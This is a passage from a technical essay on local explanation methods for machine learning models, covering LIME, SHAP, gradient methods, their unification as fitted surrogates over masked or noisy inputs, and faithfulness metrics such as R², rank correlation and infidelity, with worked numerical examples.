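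Another test used a model designed to fool explainers. The model predicted reoffending from race on realistic inputs and from an unrelated column on artificial-looking ones. Averaged over ten people, Neighbourhood SHAP gave the unrelated column no weight and gave race a larger share than KernelSHAP did.

Another option is to fit a straight line to the model on nearby inputs, without masks. When Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tried this on the two-variable model, the line gave x₂ a positive score just to the left of the boundary, for x₁ between −0.4 and 0, although raising x₂ there lowers the output. The neighbourhood included inputs from across the boundary, where x₂ has the opposite effect and is twice as strong.

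### When global features take over

LIME can also work without masks on numerical columns. In the setup that Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) studied in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, LIME draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, then weights them by their actual distance from the original input. They argue that, even with this weighting, features that influence predictions everywhere obscure features that matter only in a small region. In a decision tree, for example, the questions near the root affect almost every prediction, while those near the leaves affect only a few.

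To measure this, they defined *Local Fidelity*:

$$\text{LocalFid}(x, s_x) = \mathrm{Acc}_{x_i \in V_x}\big(b(x_i), s_x(x_i)\big)$$

where b is the classifier, s_x is the surrogate for input x, and V_x is a ball around x from which the test points come uniformly. Acc is an accuracy score. They used AUC, which is 1 when the surrogate ranks the points perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. The radius of the ball is a percentage of the distance from x to the farthest point in the dataset, so the user can ask how faithful a surrogate is at each scale.

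One experiment used the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. A random forest learned the curved border between the crescents, and LIME explained its predictions at three well-separated points. The border runs in different directions near the three points, but LIME's straight-line approximations all had similar slopes, close to that of the best single line through the whole dataset. Local Fidelity was clearly worse in small balls than in large ones.

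Narrowing LIME's kernel raised the average Local Fidelity on half-moons from 0.89 to 0.96. The paper's own method, which finds the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer and samples around that point, reached 0.97, so most of LIME's shortfall on this dataset came from the kernel width. On a credit-default dataset, kernel width was not the main problem: narrowing it raised the score only from 0.67 to 0.70, while the paper's method reached 0.85. If the user wants to know where the decision changes, the best place to sample may therefore not be around the input.

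A similar problem affects Shapley values. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses a model that returns x₁ + x₂ when a switch, x₆, is negative and x₃ + x₄ when it is positive. When x₆ is negative, a small change to x₃ has no effect. But x₃ still generally has a nonzero Shapley value, because some subsets leave out x₆, and the value that replaces it can be positive. In the paper's experiment, the top-scoring features included 41% of the truly active ones under Shapley values and 53% under LIME, compared with 50% under a global measure, which gives every input the same feature scores.

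The 41% is lower than exact Shapley values should give. When every feature is uniform between −1 and 1, as in the experiment, an active feature's Shapley value is three quarters of the feature's value, and an inactive one's is a quarter. Ranking features by the size of these scores, with the switch left out, would find about 80% of the active ones. The inactive half of the model does leak into the explanation, but probably less than the experiment suggests.

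### Can an explanation recover a simple model?

Han and colleagues propose a minimal test for any explanation method, which they call *model recovery*. If the model is already as simple as the surrogate (for instance, both are linear), then some neighbourhood of the type the method uses should produce a surrogate identical to the model.

Take a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d with continuous inputs. Under the zero rule, its masked function is

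$$F(m) = (w_1 x_1)\, m_1 + \dots + (w_d x_d)\, m_d$$

A linear surrogate fits a linear model over masked inputs exactly, but its coefficients are the products wᵢxᵢ, not the weights wᵢ. A surrogate fitted to inputs with added Gaussian noise recovers the weights. If a loan score rises by 2 points for every thousand of income, masking gives income a coefficient of 100 for an applicant who earns 50,000 and 20 for one who earns 10,000. Adding noise gives 2 points per thousand for both.

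Masking can pass the test on linear models if the surrogate takes the altered input instead of the mask, which in effect divides each coefficient by xᵢ. But Han and colleagues show that this repair fails for a model made of sine waves, f(x) = Σ sin(wᵢxᵢ), even with a surrogate of the same form. As with sin(x) at π, the masked function is flat in a feature whenever wᵢxᵢ is a multiple of π, so no choice of mask distribution can reveal wᵢ. (They state the condition as an inequality, |wᵢ| ≥ nπ/xᵢ, which is looser than this argument supports. But the difficulty does extend beyond exact multiples, because masking reveals the sine at only one point besides zero, and many frequencies give the same value there.)

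They checked the linear case by training a linear regression to predict life expectancy from 20 features, such as health spending and infant mortality, in World Health Organization data on countries between 2000 and 2015. They then explained the model's predictions for 100 test points and compared each explanation with the model's weights. SmoothGrad and plain gradients recovered the weights. LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out recovered the weights multiplied by the input, as did Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, two gradient methods that include this multiplication themselves.

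This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that the product is a worse explanation. The 100 is what someone needs if they ask how many points an applicant's income contributed, while the 2 is for someone who asks what a raise would do. But the product depends on what zero means. Han and colleagues scaled every feature from 0 to 1, so "removing" a country's health spending meant setting it to the lowest value in the dataset.

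### Where masks are the better choice

Han and colleagues recommend masks for words and documents, which can't change by a small amount. Masking also shows the effect of removing an input, which the slope of the model at the original input does not. A user of a search assistant may want to know whether the answer would have been the same without a particular document, and the developer of the newsgroup classifier would want to know whether it still works without the word "Posting".

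Small noise does not guarantee sensible inputs either. Li and colleagues warn that Gaussian neighbourhoods usually ignore dependencies between features, so many samples can land in regions irrelevant to the model's task.

Raising the keep probability p also makes a masked neighbourhood tighter. By the distance formula above, the typical distance is 0.71 at p = 0.5, 0.32 at p = 0.9 and 0.10 at p = 0.99, as a fraction of the distance to the fully masked input. Narrowing LIME's kernel can have the same effect. Tan and colleagues weight a uniform mask with h missing features by exp(−h/σ²), which is equivalent to keeping each feature independently with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), as in Koriche and colleagues' neighbourhood. A kernel width of σ = 1 gives p = 0.73, and σ = 0.5 gives p = 0.98.

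The two routes differ in practice because weighting cannot make up for samples that LIME never drew. With 20 features and σ = 0.25, a mask with one feature missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about one uniform mask in 50,000 has fewer than two features missing. LIME also includes a penalty that pulls its coefficients towards zero, and with weights this small the penalty dominates the fit. Tan and colleagues found that the surrogate was then nearly constant, with an R² close to zero. (R² is one minus the surrogate's squared error divided by the variance of the masked function.) They recommend drawing from the tighter distribution directly, which gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. At σ = 0.25, however, only about two in a million 20-feature masks drawn using their formula would remove anything. If their code followed the formula, nearly every sample would be the original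 image, so stability at that setting would mean little.

Raising the keep probability p makes changes to the input rarer but no smaller. In the two-variable model, the surrogate's weight for x₁ approaches the leave-one-out score of x₁ as p approaches 1. That score is 8 − 2 = 6 for every positive x₁, regardless of its distance from the boundary.

### What a tighter neighbourhood misses

If either of two features can substitute for the other, removing just one doesn't change the model's output, and a tight neighbourhood contains few inputs that lack both. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe a model that returns x₃ if x₁ or x₂ is above 1, and zero otherwise. All three features of the input are 1.001, and the replacement values for removed features are drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. LIME, which gives more weight to inputs with fewer features removed, scored x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 0.028, 0.018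 and 0.624. SHAP scored them at 0.090, 0.090 and 0.819.

With independent masks, the surrogate's weight for x₁ in this example is about 0.56p(1 − p), because x₁ matters only when x₃ is present and x₂ is missing. The weight is 0.14 at p = 0.5, 0.05 at p = 0.9 and 0.006 at p = 0.99. But removing x₁ and x₂ together cuts the average output from 1 to 0.44. Similarly, if two retrieved documents stated the same fact, neither would appear to matter at a high keep probability.

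Drawing more samples helps only slowly. In 1,000 masks with p = 0.99, each feature is missing about ten times, but a given pair of features is missing together in only about one in ten such batches. An explainer that adds a term for each pair would therefore usually have no data on the model's output when both features are missing.

The loss does not show up in the surrogate's R², which improves. For "never" and "fails", with the invented scores from before and the other four words in place, the best linear surrogate does as follows:

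| Keep probability | Masks with both words missing | R² | Surrogate's prediction with both missing (model: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.29 | −1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.89 | −4.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.99 | −4.90 |

The interaction between the words is equally strong in every row. It affects R² less as p rises because the version with both words missing, which reveals the interaction, becomes rare. Meanwhile, the surrogate's prediction for that version gets steadily worse.

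## Does it still make sense to separate surrogates, attributions and gradients?

People usually sort explanation methods by purpose. A surrogate imitates the model near one input, an attribution divides credit for the output among the features, and a gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. For a loan applicant, a surrogate can estimate what the score would be if parts of the application were missing, an attribution gives how many points income contributed, and a gradient gives how fast the score rises with income. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers often study gradient methods separately from methods that query the model on altered inputs.

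The groups overlap in what they compute far more than their names suggest, although people still want different things from them.

### Credit scores as predictions

A linear surrogate fitted over masks is already an attribution, because it gives each feature one weight. If features are masked independently, that weight is the feature's average effect on the output.

Turning an attribution into a surrogate takes one extra number. Given any scores φ₁, …, φₙ, add an intercept φ₀ and write

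$$g(m) = \varphi_0 + \varphi_1 m_1 + \dots + \varphi_n m_n$$

A list of feature scores can predict an output for every mask if we add up the scores of the features that are present. Subhash and colleagues are right that the list alone has no rule for making predictions, but masks make this one an obvious choice. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all share this additive form and differ only in how they compute the scores, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

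Once the scores make predictions, we can check the predictions. The filter that flags a message when at least two of three suspicious words are present gives these results:

| Scores used as weights | No words | One word | Two words | Three words | R² under uniform masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Filter's actual output) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Banzhaf values: 0.5 each, intercept −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
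| Shapley values: 1/3 each, intercept 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out: 0 each, intercept 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The Banzhaf values fit better because they are the least-squares weights for uniform masks. The Shapley values are exact for the empty and the full message, since they must sum to the total change in output, but this constraint makes them less accurate for the messages in between. On the six messages with one or two words, a surrogate without the sum constraint fits perfectly, while the Shapley values are off by 1/3 every time. The constraint is therefore an extra requirement that doesn't improve the fit. It makes sense if the scores have to account for the whole prediction, such as every point of an applicant's credit score.

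### Three choices behind 26 methods

The framework of Covert and colleagues defines a method by its removal rule, the model behaviour it examines and the way it summarises each feature's influence on that behaviour. The framework covers 26 methods from computer vision, statistics and game theory.

Most of these methods explain the model's prediction, but some explain its error. Suppose a model approves a loan partly because a high income raised its prediction, and the applicant then defaults. SHAP gives income a positive value because it raised the prediction. LossSHAP, which applies Shapley values to the model's error on that applicant, gives income a negative value because it made the prediction worse. Other methods average the error over a whole dataset, so they explain the model in general rather than a single prediction.

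The summary can be the effect of removing one feature from the full input, the effect of adding one feature to the empty input, a Shapley value, or the weights of a linear surrogate. RISE, a method for images, uses the model's average output over the random masks that keep a given patch. Covert and colleagues point out that this is close to the Banzhaf value, which also subtracts the average output over masks that remove the patch.

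The missing subtraction changes how to read the scores. Under uniform masks, RISE gives "never" and "fails" scores of 0.5 and 0, while their Banzhaf values are 1.5 and 0.5. If every feature has the same keep probability p, a RISE score equals the average output plus (1 − p) times the surrogate's weight. Both rank the features the same way, but RISE gives a feature with no effect the average output, here −0.25, instead of zero.

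Users can combine the three choices freely. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing the removal rules, behaviours and summaries of existing ones.

They also show that LIME's summary, a weighted linear fit, includes several of the others as special cases. Suppose we turn off LIME's penalty and give weight only to the masks that remove at most one feature. For n features there are n + 1 such masks, and the surrogate has n weights and an intercept, so it fits exactly and its weights are the leave-one-out scores. If we give weight only to the masks that keep at most one feature, the weights become the effects of adding each feature to the empty input. Uniform weights give Banzhaf values, and the Shapley kernel gives Shapley values. (LIME's default settings include the penalty, so its ordinary output matches none of these exactly.)

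Several of the 26 methods return a set of features instead of scores, for example the smallest set that keeps the output high. Gradient methods are outside the framework because they examine very small changes to a feature rather than its removal.

### Gradients as fitted surrogates

The gradient of a model at an input is a list of slopes, one per feature, each of which gives the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. To include gradients in local function approximation, their general definition of an explanation, Han and colleagues changed the loss. Squared error compares the outputs of the model and the surrogate, whereas their *gradient-matching loss* compares the slopes:

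$$\ell_{gm}(f, g, x_0, \xi) = \big\|\nabla_\xi f(x_0 \oplus \xi) - \nabla_\xi g(x_0 \oplus \xi)\big\|^2$$

The symbols are as in the general definition, and ⊕ stands for addition or multiplication. Functions with identical slopes can differ by a constant, so this loss does not determine the surrogate's intercept. Han and colleagues suggest setting it to the model's output at zero. That is correct for a linear model, but for a nonlinear model it makes the surrogate exact at the zero input and possibly wrong at x₀. An intercept of f(x₀) − w·x₀ would make the surrogate exact at x₀.

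Their Theorem 1 uses this loss to recover four gradient methods. A linear surrogate has the same slopes w everywhere, so with additive Gaussian noise the loss is the average squared distance between w and the model's gradient at the noisy inputs. The average gradient minimizes this loss, which gives SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, the average becomes the plain gradient at x₀.

Integrated Gradients comes from multiplying the input by noise. It averages the gradient over copies of the whole input scaled by every factor from 0 to 1, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's value. This last multiplication follows from the chain rule when we differentiate with respect to the noise. If the factors are restricted to a range just below 1, the result approaches Gradient × Input, the gradient at x₀ times x₀.

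Theorem 2 covers the methods that use masks and squared error: LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out. C-LIME, the version of LIME with Gaussian noise, fits the definition as it stands. This gives eight methods in total:

| Method | Altered inputs | What the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | x₀ plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes |
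| Integrated Gradients | x₀ times a random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | x₀ times a random number just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | x₀ under masks weighted by the exponential kernel | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | x₀ under masks weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Leave-one-out | x₀ with one feature removed | Drop in output |

Much of this unification is nearly automatic. The average of a set of values has the smallest mean squared distance from them, so any method that averages gradients solves some gradient-matching problem. For LIME and KernelSHAP, Han and colleagues themselves call the equivalence "mostly by definition". The table is still useful because it shows each method's neighbourhood and loss.

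### When matching outputs and matching slopes agree

Agarwal and colleagues proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same explanation on average if both use the same Gaussian noise, even though they use different losses.

C-LIME fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs at the noisy inputs, written a below. It drops LIME's distance weights, because the Gaussian already favours nearby inputs, and it also drops the penalty and the sorting of values into ranges. If the noise is independent across features and has variance σ², the regression weight for feature i is

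$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

By Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, this covariance equals σ² times the average slope of f in feature i. Dividing by σ² leaves the average slope, which is SmoothGrad's score. For f(x) = x³ at x₀ = 1, for example, both methods give 3 + 3σ², while the plain gradient is 3.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that SmoothGrad is the gradient of a smoothed model, whose value at each point is the average output over noise around that point. With either Gaussian noise or independent masks, each weight of a fitted linear surrogate is a covariance divided by a variance, and it equals a slope of the average output. That slope is taken with respect to the centre of the noise in the Gaussian case and the keep probabilities in the masked case. A mask-based linear surrogate is therefore also a gradient method, applied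 to the average of the masked function.

This match holds only for signed gradients. Some versions of SmoothGrad average the absolute values of the gradients. These averages are never negative, so in general they can't be the weights of a fitted surrogate, which can be negative.

The equivalence between SmoothGrad and C-LIME also requires a model without jumps. Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, but it fails for a model that returns 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The gradient of this model is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist, so SmoothGrad gives zero. C-LIME, applied at the threshold, gives a slope of about 0.4/σ. Decision trees and random forests have jumps like this, so for them it still matters whether a method uses gradients or outputs.

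Agarwal and colleagues trained small neural networks on three datasets: simulated points, Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. The two methods' explanations grew closer on average as the number of samples increased, and they agreed from about 100 samples, far fewer than the researchers' theory required. The real datasets had at most 15 features, so 100 samples may not be enough for images or long texts.

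Even where SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in the limit, SmoothGrad needs access to gradients, while C-LIME needs only the model's outputs and so can explain a model behind a web service. However, SmoothGrad usually needs fewer samples. If the model is linear, for example, a single gradient gives all the weights, but C-LIME's regression needs at least one more sample than there are features.

### Checking the other equivalences

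Some rows of the table of eight methods need more care than Han and colleagues' summary suggests. For leave-one-out, they list the altered inputs as x₀ multiplied by a random vector with a single 1, which, read literally, keeps one feature and removes all the others. If the features are "never" and "fails" and the other words stay in place, a surrogate fitted to those inputs without an intercept would have weights of −1 and −2, while the leave-one-out scores are 4 and 3.

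The derivation in their appendix avoids this because the 1 there marks the feature to remove, and the surrogate is fitted to the drop in output. Each vector determines one weight, so the fit is exact and the weights are the leave-one-out scores. But fitting the drop violates their condition that the loss be zero exactly when model and surrogate agree. Fitting the surrogate to the model's output on the n + 1 masks with at most one feature missing gives the same scores and satisfies the condition.

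Their table also defines the surrogate without an intercept. Omitting it doesn't change the weights under Gaussian noise centred on zero, but it does under masks, because their entries don't average zero. Under uniform masks, the weight of "never" drops from 1.5 to 0.67, and the weight of "fails" changes sign, from 0.5 to −0.33.

For Integrated Gradients, all features should share one random scale. The paper's summary table uses a single number, which is correct, but the appendix uses a vector with an entry for each feature. Suppose the model is the majority function, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ − 2x₁x₂x₃, of three continuous inputs, all equal to 1. With one shared scale, each input's score is 1/3, and the scores sum to the change in output, as Integrated Gradients requires. With an independent scale for each input, each score is 1/2 and the sum is 1.5. These are again the Shapley and Banzhaf values,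 respectively, which also differ in whether all features share one random keep probability.

Han and colleagues also tested the equivalences in practice. They explained predictions for 100 test points with seven of the methods, all except C-LIME. They computed each explanation twice, once with Captum, a library of explanation methods from Meta, and once by minimising the loss in their framework. For a neural network trained to predict life expectancy, each method's two sets of explanations were very similar. They report similar results for other networks and for data on home-equity loans.

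The reconstructions mainly confirm that the algebra and the code are right. The pattern of agreement between methods is more informative. As in the linear regression test, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input agreed with the three mask methods, whose scores also include multiplication by the input, rather than with SmoothGrad and the plain gradient.

The agreement within the larger group is probably partly due to the model. The network's mean squared error on test data was 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, only slightly below the 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ of a plain linear regression, which suggests that the network was close to linear. The five methods no longer all agree on the majority function, which has strong interactions. Leave-one-out and Gradient × Input both give 0, while KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients both give 1/3, so even there the split is not between mask methods and gradient methods.

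### Methods that do not fit

A surrogate fitted to a model depends only on the model's outputs or gradients, so two networks that compute the same function must get the same explanation. Some popular methods can give such networks different explanations, including guided backpropagation, which modifies how gradients are calculated.

For example, suppose one network returns its input x directly and another computes max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), which also equals x. At x = −1, the gradient is 1 for both. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backwards through each max(·, 0) unit, so it gives 1 for the first network and 0 for the second. No surrogate fitted to the function alone could give both answers. Adebayo and colleagues raise a more practical objection to guided backpropagation. In an experiment described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they replaced a trained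 image classifier's weights with random values, and guided backpropagation produced similar-looking maps.

Han and colleagues also exclude DeepLIFT because its results depend on how the network computes its function. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. The 2026 taxonomy is less strict. In networks made only of linear layers and increasing activation functions, one version of DeepLIFT agrees with Integrated Gradients when the input is close to the reference. This agreement breaks down in networks with attention or skip connections, such as the transformers used in current language models.

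Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, is a harder case. It weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Han and colleagues group it with methods whose explanations don't depend on the model, but the taxonomy describes the evidence from randomised weights as mixed. The map's dependence on the choice of an internal layer is a firmer reason to leave Grad-CAM out.

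Rules and counterfactuals fall outside for another reason. They answer different questions. Anchors, a method from LIME's inventors, looks for a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. For a message with all three suspicious words, "the first two words are present" is such a rule, since the filter flags the message with or without the third. The rule gives no prediction for messages missing either of the first two words. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would flip the prediction, such as deleting any two of the suspicious words. Both methods can use masked inputs, but neither assigns a score to each word or minimises an average error over a neighbourhood.

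### One formula, several purposes

Han and colleagues propose function approximation as a common goal for the field. Their theorems show that many methods can be written as approximations, but not that users want approximations from these methods.

Dividing credit requires deciding what division is fair, which a smaller error doesn't determine. Covert and colleagues compare two possible requirements. Shapley values meet the first, the sum constraint. Banzhaf values meet the second, which is that if two features merge into one, the merged feature's value equals the sum of the original two. If the first two words of the majority filter merge into a phrase, the phrase has a value of 1 under both methods. The separate words' Banzhaf values also sum to 1, but their Shapley values sum to only 2/3. This difference matters for text, where a user might mask either words or phrases. Covert and colleagues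 conclude that the better requirement may depend on the use.

C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same weights in the limit, but people can use those weights for different purposes. A C-LIME user who wants to predict the model's output on nearby inputs should check the surrogate's error, because a straight line may fit badly. The usual SmoothGrad procedure never compares a prediction with the model's output, so it doesn't reveal a bad fit, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants the average slope.

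### Sorting methods by their assumptions

The 2026 taxonomy offers another way to organise the field. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still groups methods into families, but it compares them by five choices, most of which correspond to parts of a neighbourhood:

| Choice | Question | Counterpart for masked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Removal rule |
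| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Values that stand in for removed features |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | None for a fixed set of masks; Integrated Gradients uses a straight line |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as local? | Mask distribution |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | None |

The conservation rule lets the taxonomy include DeepLIFT and similar methods, which Han and colleagues have to leave out. The taxonomy also doesn't require all methods to share a goal. However, its categories overlap, because a value function often already includes a reference, and LIME needs a value function as much as SHAP does.

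The taxonomy implies that when two methods disagree about a prediction, their disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that they share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices. This is a useful warning against treating every disagreement as a fault in one of the methods, but the claim is too strong.

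The taxonomy's own example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), shows why. With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With a reference of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. The first feature's score drops to 0 because its value is the same in the reference and the input. But the second feature goes from 0 in the reference to 1 in the input both times, and its score still doubles. In an additive model such as x₁ + x₂, its score would be 1 both times. Two users who compare these scores and know which references produced them can therefore infer that the features interact.

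## Which masks does each faithfulness metric use?

A faithfulness metric has its own neighbourhood, with a removal rule and a choice of masks that may differ from those used to produce the explanation.

Some faithfulness metrics draw masks at random, independently of the explanation, so every explanation of a prediction gets the same test. In others, the explanation determines the masks, usually because the metric removes the features with the highest scores. If one method ranks "never" highest and another ranks "fails" highest, such a metric tests the first on the sentence without "never" and the second on the sentence without "fails". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* formally makes a similar distinction between explanations that determine the comparison inputs and explanations that only predict what happens on them.

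| Metric | Masks | What it uses from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| R² | Random, often uniform | A predicted output for each mask |
| Linear datamodeling score | Random | A ranking of the masks |
| Infidelity | Random, from any distribution the evaluator picks | A predicted drop in output for each mask |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random, with a fixed number of features removed | Differences between scores, up to a common scale |
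| Sensitivity-n | As above, for several numbers of removed features | As above |
| Deletion and insertion curves | Determined by the explanation | The order of the features |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Determined by the explanation | A set of top features |

The last column also shows what each metric ignores. A deletion curve, for example, does not change if the score for "never" rises from 4 to 400 while the score for "fails" stays at 3.

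### R² over random masks

Written as a formula, R² is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(F(m) - g(m))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(F(m))}$$

The expectation and the variance use the same mask distribution. Kang and colleagues weight all 2ⁿ masks equally. They estimate R² from 10,000 random masks per input and report the average over inputs. Since R² has no lower limit, a few inputs whose outputs barely vary under masking can greatly lower the average.

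The mask distribution can determine which surrogate scores best. For example, we can compare three surrogates for the filter that flags a message when at least two of three suspicious words are present. One uses the Banzhaf values, one uses the Shapley values, and one is the least-squares fit at a keep probability of 0.9.

| Surrogate | Weight of each word | Intercept | R² under uniform masks | R² at keep probability 0.9 |
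|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf values | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.30 |
| Shapley values | 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.10 |
| Fit at p = 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.486 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The order reverses, although the model and the surrogates stay the same. The Banzhaf surrogate is off by 0.25 on every message, so its mean squared error is 0.0625 under both distributions, but the variance of the filter's output changes. Under uniform masks, the filter flags half of the messages and the variance is 0.25. At a keep probability of 0.9, it flags 97% of them and the variance is 0.027, so the Banzhaf surrogate does worse than a constant prediction of 0.97.

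Many attribution methods supply no intercept, so the evaluator has to choose one. Giving each set of weights its best intercept raises the R² of the third surrogate under uniform masks from 0.18 to 0.44, and that of the Banzhaf weights at p = 0.9 from −1.30 to −0.69, but the order of the three still reverses.

### The highest R² a linear surrogate can reach

Under uniform masks, no linear surrogate for the filter can score above 0.75. We can calculate this maximum for any masked function with the Fourier transform that Kang and colleagues use to find interactions.

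Give each feature a sign sᵢ, which is −1 if the feature is present and +1 if it is missing. Any masked function is then a sum of products of signs, with one coefficient c_T for each subset T of the features:

$$F(m) = \sum_{T} c_T \prod_{i \in T} s_i$$

Under uniform masks, each sign is equally likely to be −1 or +1, independently of the others. Every product except the constant term therefore averages zero, and any two different products are uncorrelated. This makes the variance of F the sum of all the squared coefficients except that of the constant. A linear surrogate can match the constant and the single-feature terms, but it is uncorrelated with every term that involves two or more features. Those terms remain as error, so the best possible R² is

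$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\sum_i c_i^2}{\sum_{T \neq \varnothing} c_T^2}$$

This is the share of the variance that the single-feature terms carry. For the filter, the expansion is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}(s_1 + s_2 + s_3) + \tfrac{1}{4}s_1 s_2 s_3$$

Each of the four terms after the constant contributes 1/16 to the variance. Three of them involve a single word, so a surrogate with only single-word terms can explain at most 3/4 of the variance. Adding terms for pairs of words would not raise this limit, because the expansion has no pair terms.

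The ceiling can be much lower. It is 0.29 for "never" and "fails", because the interaction accounts for 71% of the variance. It is zero for a filter that flags a message when exactly one of two words is present, because both Banzhaf values are zero and the best linear surrogate is a constant.

A low R² may therefore reflect the model rather than a poor fit. More masks or a better regression can improve a poor fit, but if even the best linear explanation would score low, the surrogate needs interactions. To estimate that best score, an evaluator can fit a linear regression without a penalty to many masks and score it on new ones. If the explanation scores about as well as this regression, no other linear explanation would do much better on those masks.

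The ceiling for a linear surrogate also depends on the mask distribution. With independent masks at keep probability p, it equals p(1 − p)Σwᵢ²/Var(F), where the wᵢ are the least-squares weights at that p. A higher p gives a tighter neighbourhood around the full input. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the filter's ceiling falls from 0.75 to 0.32 to 0.04, while the ceiling for the sentence with "never" and "fails" rises to 0.99. The filter's ceiling falls because removing a single word from the full message never changes its output, so all the variation near the full message comes from removing several words together.

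### Rank correlation over random masks

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, attribute a language model's response to the sentences of the text it had as context. One of their metrics is the *linear datamodeling score*, which Park and colleagues introduced for attributing a model's behaviour to its training examples. The evaluator draws masks m₁, …, m_K at random, adds up the scores of the features each mask keeps, and compares the sums with the model's outputs:

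$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\big(\{F(m_1), \dots, F(m_K)\},\; \{\varphi \cdot m_1, \dots, \varphi \cdot m_K\}\big)$$

Here φ is the list of scores, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists it compares put the masks in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The output F is the probability of the original response. The definition does not specify the mask distribution, although ContextCite draws uniform masks to fit its surrogate.

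A rank correlation doesn't depend on the intercept or the overall scale of the scores. It also gives the same result for probabilities as for log-odds, since both rank the masks in the same order. This is convenient for ContextCite, which fits its surrogate to log-odds but computes the correlation on probabilities.

The metric cannot separate the three surrogates for the filter. Each gives equal positive weights to the words, so each ranks messages by the number of suspicious words present. Under uniform masks, all three get a score of 0.92. At a keep probability of 0.9 the score would be different, but the three would still tie. (Leave-one-out gives every word zero, so its sums don't vary and the correlation is undefined.)

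The same happens with unequal weights. The narrow and broad surrogates for our sentence put its four versions in the same order, so both get a rank correlation of 0.4 under uniform masks, but their R² values are −1.86 and 0.29. Rank correlation is enough for deciding which sentences to cut first from a long context, but not for predicting how much the output will change.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced infidelity to measure how well scores predict changes in output. A random vector I says how far each feature moves from its original value, and the metric compares the change that the scores predict with the change in the model's output:

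$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I \cdot \varphi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower values are better. To use masks, let Iᵢ be zero if feature i stays and the difference between its original and replacement values if it is removed. If aᵢ is φᵢ times that difference, which puts the score in units of the output, infidelity becomes

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i a_i (1 - m_i) - [F(1, \dots, 1) - F(m)]\Big)^2\Big]$$

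This is the mean squared error of a surrogate with weights aᵢ whose intercept makes it exact on the original input.

That condition can change the ranking. Under uniform masks, the filter's Shapley values have a lower (better) infidelity than its Banzhaf values, 0.083 against 0.125, but the Banzhaf values have the higher R², 0.75 against 0.67. The difference comes entirely from the intercept, because the Banzhaf surrogate can predict 1.25 for the full message under R², while infidelity requires a prediction of 1. Infidelity is lowest, at 0.078, when each word has a weight of 0.375, which neither method assigns.

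An evaluator's choice of distribution for I also determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues show that if I removes one feature at a time, the leave-one-out scores are optimal. If I changes one feature by a tiny amount, the gradient is optimal. If the masks are drawn from the Shapley kernel, the Shapley values are optimal, but only when the mask that removes everything has infinite weight. Without that mask, the optimal score for each word in the filter is 0.4, not 1/3.

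Yeh and colleagues also use this freedom to design new tests. They argue that removing scattered pixels from an image loses little information because the surrounding pixels remain, so they remove random squares instead.

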